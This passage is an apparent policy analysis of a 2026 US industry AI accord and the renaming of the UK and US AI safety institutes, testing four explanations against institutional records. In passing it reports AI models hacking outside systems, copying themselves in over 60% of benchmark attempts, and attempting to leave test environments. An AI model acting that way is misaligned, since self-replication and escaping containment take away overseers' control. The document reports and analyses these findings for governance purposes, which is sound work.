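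Neither title of the accord contains the word "safety", but by Mascellino's account the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety. If that is the accord's own wording, Trump signed a text about "AI safety" on the day he told his officials to stop writing "AI", almost sixteen months after his commerce secretary took "safety" out of the institute's name. Huang, sitting beside Trump, said, "Safety is how trust is earned", which is close to what Joe Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said in 2024.

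In 2023 Biden's White House had already collected voluntary commitments on safety and security from a larger group of companies, which included every signatory of the accord except xAI. The accord is more specific about who inside a company should check whom. Google and Meta also signed it, though they had not signed the Paris Call when it launched in November.

### What "morally binding" means

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but it is not legally binding. It created no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino notes, and a company that dismissed its auditor the next day would not have broken any law.

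Listed American companies check their financial accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and a committee of independent directors. But the law requires their checks, a public board inspects the auditors, and an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison. The AI companies copied the structure without the penalties. As Mascellino describes the four layers, the last report goes to the company's own board, so neither the government nor the public would necessarily learn that a control had failed.

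The wording makes the accord weaker still. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin considers the safeguards sensible but notes that the pledge rests on the words "believe" and "should". Under consumer-protection law, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives the public about what it does, but a statement that developers "should" have an independent auditor is hard to use against them because it isn't a claim that any of them has one.

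The companies did have reasons to keep their word. A broken promise would embarrass them and could strengthen the case for laws that some of them wanted to avoid. They also knew the administration could act against them without a new law, because in June it had used export controls against two of Anthropic's models. But that kind of pressure depends on what officials want at the time. They can punish a company whose audits are in order because they are angry with it for other reasons, or overlook a missing auditor because they need the company's products.

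Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that Trump suggested a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", and promised to consult the industry and, within days, name someone to oversee the accord. The accord would have given that person no power to demand a document or impose a fine.

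#### Self-regulation and its critics

The administration presented the lack of compulsion as a strength. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that JD Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the framework "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, though he thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

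There is a fair case for starting this way, because developers know their own systems better than legislators do and can change a control within weeks when a new model behaves unexpectedly. A law might take years to pass and then require tests that are no longer needed. The accord also leaves room for later legislation, because the signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

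The critics' main objection is about incentives. Martin argues that the pledge will not slow anyone down until companies lose more from a safety failure than they gain by racing ahead. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that voluntary rules need binding enforcement or federal oversight behind them. News from the day of the signing supports the critics. The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu noted. On that account, OpenAI's staff had already seen the danger, so more monitoring would not have helped much. The board committee might have helped, if its members were willing to overrule the executives in the middle of a race with Anthropic and Google.

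Amodei, the signatory who had argued most openly for slowing down, called the accord only "a start". He told reporters that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion". His company, Anthropic, was more explicit with investors. A leaked prospectus for its planned stock market listing, which Reuters reported on that week, warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Shareholders can sue a company that plays down a risk in its prospectus, which gives its lawyers a strong reason to be frank there, but the accord gives them no similar reason to be frank with the public.

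### The Super Intelligence Force and the senators' letter

On Sunday 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. Its job is to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to his post, quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). He added that it would protect the interests and improve the lives of all Americans. That could include protecting them from dangerous models, but he did not mention the accord, testing or any particular risk. It is unclear whether the force was meant to replace the ten-member committee he had described five days earlier. Blazakis feared that a body of this kind could make AI's risks harder to manage.

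On 14 October the news site CyberScoop reported that two senators who wanted more than a pledge, the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Mike Rounds, had written a letter asking for federal AI safety standards. Such standards would fill a gap in the accord, whose auditors are supposed to judge whether a company's controls are working, although the companies decide among themselves what good practice is. One developer might count a control as working if it catches most attempts by a model to leave its test environment, while another might require it to catch all of them, and both could pass their audits. A federal standard could set the same threshold for both.

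Cantwell had also been the lead sponsor of the 2024 Senate bill on the AI Safety Institute, but Ted Cruz stopped that bill. She now had a Republican partner, Rounds, who was asking for safety standards two weeks after his party's president had told the companies to police themselves.

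## Four readings of the change, tested against the record

By the time Cantwell and Rounds asked for federal AI safety standards, people had been arguing for twenty months about why governments had taken "safety" out of the names of their institutes. Some think governments put growth before safety. Others think the new names protected work that went on much as before. A third explanation is that the institutes' remit still covered weapons and crime but no longer covered bias and other social harms. A fourth is that governments made AI a matter of national security, with the secrecy and military ties that usually follow.

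Each explanation leads to different expectations about an institute's mandate, its money and staff, its access to models, its published work, its independence, and the binding rules behind it.

### Governments put growth before safety

Some people who accept this explanation welcome the change. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praises Vance's Paris speech for ending a "fundamentally fear-based" policy under Biden. R Street argues that slow progress is itself dangerous, because restrictions would protect the leading companies and delay advances in health care. If restrictions also crippled Western developers, it argues, autocratic states would fill the gap and gain more say over what people can read and write.

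In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, Kraus (2025) describes the same change with regret. His best example is the G7, the group of large democratic economies. In a 2023 code of conduct, its members asked developers to test for biological threats and for models that could copy themselves. Their June 2025 statement on AI and prosperity does not contain the word "safety". It mainly addresses the strain on power grids and the risk that some people will miss out on the technology. Kraus found a similar change at NATO, whose 2025 plan was to adopt new technologies within 24 months and accept some risk in buying them quickly.

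His history also complicates the idea of a "retreat". The G7's statements on AI from 2016 to 2018 were mostly enthusiastic, so the caution of 2023 departed from the group's usual tone. But even those early statements mentioned safety, bias and misuse, and the 2025 statement was narrower than they were.

Kraus thinks Trump's return was a major cause, along with lobbying, competition with China and evidence that AI was useful and profitable. Trump's return cannot have been the only cause, because France began trying to loosen the AI Act in late 2023, about eighteen months after it had proposed extending the law to general-purpose models. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, also finds an early sign of the change at the 2024 Seoul summit.

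*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) similarly argues that the renamings and summit titles each had their own cause, but together moved away from checking for catastrophic risks before release as "the dominant public frame". This claim is about how governments presented their policy, and testing can continue even when ministers no longer emphasise it.

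If governments demoted safety, the institutes' mandates should have shifted towards helping industry, and the institutes should have lost money and staff. Developers would have had less reason to give them models. The institutes would have published less about danger and faced more pressure from companies, and ministers would have dropped plans for binding rules.

### New names protected the old work

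Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had asked Congress to make the US institute permanent. In MacKenzie's press release for the group, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Brad Carson of the group welcomes "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and points to the center's work on evaluating models and finding security weaknesses. The release also notes that NIST's work on AI evaluation began in Trump's first term, so a Republican could support it without defending Biden.

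An official who wanted to continue the security work done under the name "AI safety" had good reason to call it something else, and might well have done so. Kraus writes that Ted Cruz and other Republicans took the term as a euphemism for left-wing social policy. Kraus feared that the administration would come to distrust all discussion of AI risk because a small part of it touched on race or misinformation. Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, had the same worry in Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025), and pointed out that AI safety also includes protecting nuclear secrets.

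Carson had an interest in presenting the change this way. His group wanted Congress to fund the center, and Republicans would be more willing if they believed their own administration endorsed its mission. He ended his statement by asking legislators for "sufficient resources and authority". Carvao (2025) was more guarded. In an opinion piece written the day after the announcement, he thought the emphasis had moved from safety to "secure innovation".

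If this reading is right, the technical part of the mandate should have survived, along with the testers, their agreements with developers and their reports. Independence and legal powers should have changed little.

### The remit narrowed

*AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), published by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, accepts that a change of name may be only a change of name, but sees a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus" in the British case. It bases this on the ordinary meanings of the two words. People speak of safety when something might fail by itself, as in aviation or nuclear engineering, and of security when they expect an attack. Airlines check engines for cracks and airports check luggage for bombs, and better luggage checks would not help if an airline stopped looking for cracks.

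Loss of control and bias can both arise without an attacker, so on this argument the institute should have dropped both, but it dropped only bias. Peter Kyle kept loss of control and added crimes such as fraud. He seems to have chosen the subjects one by one, and bias was the one most likely to cause trouble with Washington.

Researchers have also come to use "security" more broadly than the airport example suggests. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) defines the field as the meeting point of AI and cybersecurity. This covers protecting model weights and testing whether models make cyberattacks easier, but also containing AI agents that may be malicious. A researcher who studies how to keep an agent inside its test environment can therefore accurately call that work security.

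Bias is harder to treat as a security problem, because discrimination by a lending or hiring model usually has no criminal behind it, though Sestito thought it would be a mistake to sort every problem into one group or the other. Dane Sherrets of HackerOne, a company that organises searches for software flaws, told Axios that some British safety work appeared to be continuing, such as preventing models from generating images of child sexual abuse. That work guards against criminals, which makes it easy to keep in a security institute.

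The meaning of "safety" was also narrowing. In December 2025 MPs debated AI safety, and the member who opened the debate defined the subject as the possibility that AI could directly harm or kill people. The member's examples, according to the Westminster Brief transcript, were autonomous weapons, cyberattacks, biological threats and systems escaping human control. They did not include bias, although the member had good reason to make AI safety sound important. Even people who liked the old word were moving away from the 2023 definition, which covered almost any harm.

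If this explanation is right, social harms should disappear from the mandate and from published work. It gives no reason to expect less money, worse access to models or new legal powers.

### Governments turned AI into a security matter

Political scientists call this securitisation. In his 1995 chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization*, the Danish scholar Ole Wæver objected to treating security as something that experts could measure and that was always better to have more of. He noticed that when people call a problem a security issue, they associate it with a history of armies and threats to the state, and give the state the leading role in dealing with it. He doubted that this always helps. Pollution, for example, is a serious problem, but a government shouldn't necessarily deal with it as it would with an invasion.

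Wæver then treated saying "security" as an act, like naming a ship or making a promise. A state official who calls a development a security problem "claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it". Those means may include secrecy or measures that would normally need a long debate. Wæver warned that people in power can make this claim for their own purposes, and that others cannot easily stop them.

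As Léonard and Kaunert explain in a chapter on securitisation theory, an issue becomes securitised only when an official presents it as an existential threat and an audience accepts this, so the claim can fail. The threat may also be real. The theory is about how officials gain permission to act, and they can do so by describing a danger accurately.

Other scholars look for securitisation in routine work more than in dramatic speeches. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) applies the ideas of one of them, Didier Bigo, to language model tests and alignment. It describes both as tools that let a model's owner make claims about security. It argues that they cannot deliver the guarantees people attach to them, and that risk management routines fill the gap. By that standard, the British institute was already engaged in a security practice in 2023, when its name still included "safety".

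In February 2025, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, warned that the British institute might apply "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" to models the armed forces wanted to use, and approve them too early "under the banner of security". The data used to train these models can leak to an adversary, and she did not think such flaws could simply be patched. She wanted independent evaluations, separate from industry partnerships.

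If the change reflects securitisation, defence agencies should become part of the mandate and bring more money. Testers should get stronger access to models, but less freedom to publish and less independence from the security services. The effect on binding rules is less clear. Wæver would expect exceptional measures, while *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the opposite danger, that politicians who equate national security with leadership in AI create "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". It finds that companies used this argument in their submissions on Trump's action plan, including Google, which wrote of a "global AI competition". A government could do both by refusing to pass a general law but intervening suddenly against one product.

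### Studies of the vocabulary

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) tried to measure security language in the US. They collected 25 texts from government bodies, technical organisations and the press, and marked passages with 30 codes such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation". They separated talk of threats, which has a clear enemy and calls for urgent measures, from talk of risks, which leads to precautions and ordinary regulation.

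The researchers found both militarization and regulation themes in government documents, but in very different proportions. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, 10.67% of the codings were for "militarization" and 3.34% for "regulation". The commission also referred to China 696 times. In Biden's 2023 executive order, 1.60% of the codings were for "militarization" and 20.32% for "regulation". The gap may come from the kind of body that wrote each text. It may also reflect the party in power, since most of the threat-centred documents dated from Trump's first term, but the researchers thought they had too few texts to be sure.

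The texts show that American officials had used two ways of talking about AI and security for years before the 2025 renamings. Because the texts predate the renamings, they cannot show what the renamings did. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, adds that company witnesses often spoke of hostility and competition between countries. The Biden administration was founding its safety institute at the time.

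*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compares official EU, US and Chinese texts from 2023 to 2025. It measures how often words appear within 15 words of each other, on a scale where 0 means as often as chance would predict and 1 means always. In the EU texts, the word most closely tied to "safety" was "health" (0.517), followed by "security" (0.319). In the US texts it was "robustness" (0.383), followed by "reliability" (0.342), and "security" was not among the top five. The Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was most closely tied to "stability" (0.242).

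This fits the action plan of July 2025, in which the White House justified research on controlling AI by the need for reliable systems. But Guo and Zhang put Biden's and Trump's years into one American group, so their average would hide any change between the two presidents. Their numbers instead support the conclusion that a European and an American official who both signed a text on "AI safety" may have had different things in mind, the European a product that must not injure its user and the American a system that must not break down.

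A study that counted the same terms in the same agency's documents before and after each renaming would test the four explanations better than any of these.

### The two institutes on six measures

The table shows what happened to the UK institute after February 2025 and to the US center after June 2025. The last column gives the explanation that best fits each result.

| Measure | UK institute | US center | Best fit |
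|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Lost bias; gained crime and defence work; kept loss of control | Lost discrimination, privacy and content labelling; gained foreign models and opposing foreign rules | Narrower remit in both; growth first in the US |
| Money and staff | No announced cut; over 100 technical experts; £27 million for alignment, partly private | $10 million for 2026, the same as for 2024; two directors gone in 2026 | Protected work in the UK; growth first in the US |
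| Access to models | Voluntary; early access to Mythos, then a 17-day gap | Voluntary; agreements with five developers, up from two | Protected work in both |
| Published work | Hacking, persuasion and loss of control | Chinese models and guidance; no review of an American model after June 2026 | Protected work in the UK; security in the US |
| Independence | Developers supply the models and some of the grant money | White House officials help run it | Unclear in the UK; security in the US |
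| Binding rules | No frontier AI law; cyber security bill pending | No powers for the center; export controls on two models | No clear change in the UK; security in the US |

Some of these results are weak evidence about the renamings because they were already true in 2023. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rated the British institute on six qualities drawn from political theory. Rost rated it "adequate" on accountability because it publishes reports and free software, but "failing" on corrigibility, the power to correct or stop a system, because it cannot block a release or demand changes. The US Food and Drug Administration was "strong" on both for AI medical devices, since it can order recalls and withdraw its permission to sell them. Rost notes that these ratings are one analyst's judgements. The institute's "failing" mark is fair, but it would have received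 the same mark under its old name.

Rost's evidence is more useful on published work. In a report on trends in frontier AI, the institute found that models copied themselves in over 60% of attempts on benchmark tasks, though it thought this unlikely to happen in the real world for now. The institute was therefore still openly measuring loss of control under the name "security". Rost also notes that when a developer refuses to provide a model before release, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public.

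#### Independence

The two bodies differ most in who can interfere with them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluators as those who can use their own judgement and publish what they find without undue influence from developers or from whoever provides their resources. They also need the means to run and repeat tests, and an institution that lasts.

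Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects, and the part each of the ten network members played in three joint tests, to see who meets these conditions. The institutes that led a joint test also ran the models. Britain and Singapore led a 2025 test of AI agents. Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks for it on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but there is no record that they ran a model. In the African projects, evaluators who designed a test but didn't control the computers, money or model access behind it had partial independence at most.

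Britain is on the stronger side of that divide, but it doesn't control access to the models either. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) says the institute has a level of access "that no other independent body has achieved", and attributes this to trust between the institute and the companies. That trust did not prevent the 17-day gap in September 2026. The paper also passes on a warning that such closeness can lead to capture by industry and reduce the willingness to enforce rules.

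The US center's main difficulty is with its own government. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A senior Commerce Department official said Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the center six months earlier. That would have been around April, the month Mythos was announced and Collin Burns spent four days as director.

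A center under White House management could still run careful tests. But it is no longer independent by Adan and colleagues' definition if the people who control its resources can also stop its reports, as officials did in June.

#### When the changes came

The dates count against a simple link between names and treatment. Carson's optimism about the US center proved justified for most of a year. Its staff tested DeepSeek, kept the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and added three more in May 2026. White House control and the pause in public reports came only after models had become good at hacking, and neither required renaming the center.

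The order was different in Britain, where Kyle changed the institute's remit and name on the same day, and the remit lost only what he said it would. The institute then published more about loss of control, and by late 2026 its heads were warning the prime minister about it. Khlaaf had feared that the institute would approve models too easily. Its public work suggests otherwise, although outsiders cannot check what it tells the Ministry of Defence.

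Securitisation fits the American government far better than the British institute. Britain put "security" in the institute's name but claimed no exceptional power. The US government invoked national security to take two models off the market, after naming its center for "standards and innovation". Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells had noted a 2019 prediction that governments would use export controls to restrict AI developers in this way. Lutnick's department already had export law, so it did not need "security" in the name of its testing center.

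The audience that Léonard and Kaunert describe was divided. Anthropic obeyed and OpenAI accepted a limited release, but lawyers doubted the legal basis, and members of Congress from both parties asked the center to publish again. Securitisation may also help people outside the country that does it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a state that protects itself by making its developers stop models from assisting with biological weapons, which makes everyone else safer too. They expect worse results when a state's main aim is to beat a rival, since that gives it a reason to be less careful.

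### Officials and voters

These measures cover only what governments did, and voters may have wanted something else. Carson claimed that "the public" supported the US center's mission, but the press release cites no poll. Kraus mentions a Pew survey that found 58% of American adults had heard of ChatGPT within four months of its release. The survey shows how quickly people noticed the technology, but not whether they wanted stricter rules for it.

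Election results are no better a guide. The winners of the 2024 elections in Britain and the US had made opposite promises about regulating AI, but few people in either country can have voted mainly on that issue.

A useful poll would have to avoid the term "AI safety", because one person may think of a chatbot that spreads lies and another of a machine that escapes its makers. The answers would be clearer if the poll asked whether the government should be able to stop the release of a model that fails an outside test. Without such evidence, the renamings show at most how ministers and officials wanted to be seen.

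### Whether a word has effects of its own

A new term spreads quickly when the government orders its use. NIST last updated its introductory page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), on 30 September 2026, the day after Trump signed the "Super Intelligence" order. The new term is now in the page's title and web address, but the page describes ordinary work on research, testing, guidelines and standards. The edit alone does not show that NIST started or stopped any project.

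The effect of a word is hard to separate from the effect of the instructions that come with it. NIST changed both at once in the 2025 agreement for members of its research consortium. The agreement dropped "AI fairness", the usual name for research into questions such as whether hiring software scores women lower, and the agency announced that it wanted work on "ideological bias" instead. A researcher studying hiring software could have described her work as "trustworthy AI", but the agency would still have wanted work on a different subject.

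Two cases suggest that names by themselves don't have a strong effect, though they are only a rough test. The consortium's priorities changed while its name still contained "Safety", and the British institute kept mostly the same technical work after its name changed.

Grants in Britain support the same conclusion, since the institute opened its alignment fund after the renaming. The effect of the new name on hiring is harder to judge. The word "security" may attract people from the intelligence services and put off those who study discrimination, and the institute's interim director in early 2026 had come from GCHQ. But ministers had also given the institute work with the defence laboratory, which would be a reason to hire people from intelligence whatever the institute was called.

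The choice of word can matter more when people outside the institute rely on it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes this point about military buyers. Engineers developed the traditional idea of safety for defence systems and critical infrastructure, which had to be reliable and keep working under stress. AI developers now propose replacing the older assessments with broad tests of what a model can do. A model might pass a test showing that it won't help anyone build a chemical weapon. The test doesn't measure how often the model would mistake a school bus for a military truck, but an officer who reads that it has passed its "safety evaluation" may assume that someone has checked.
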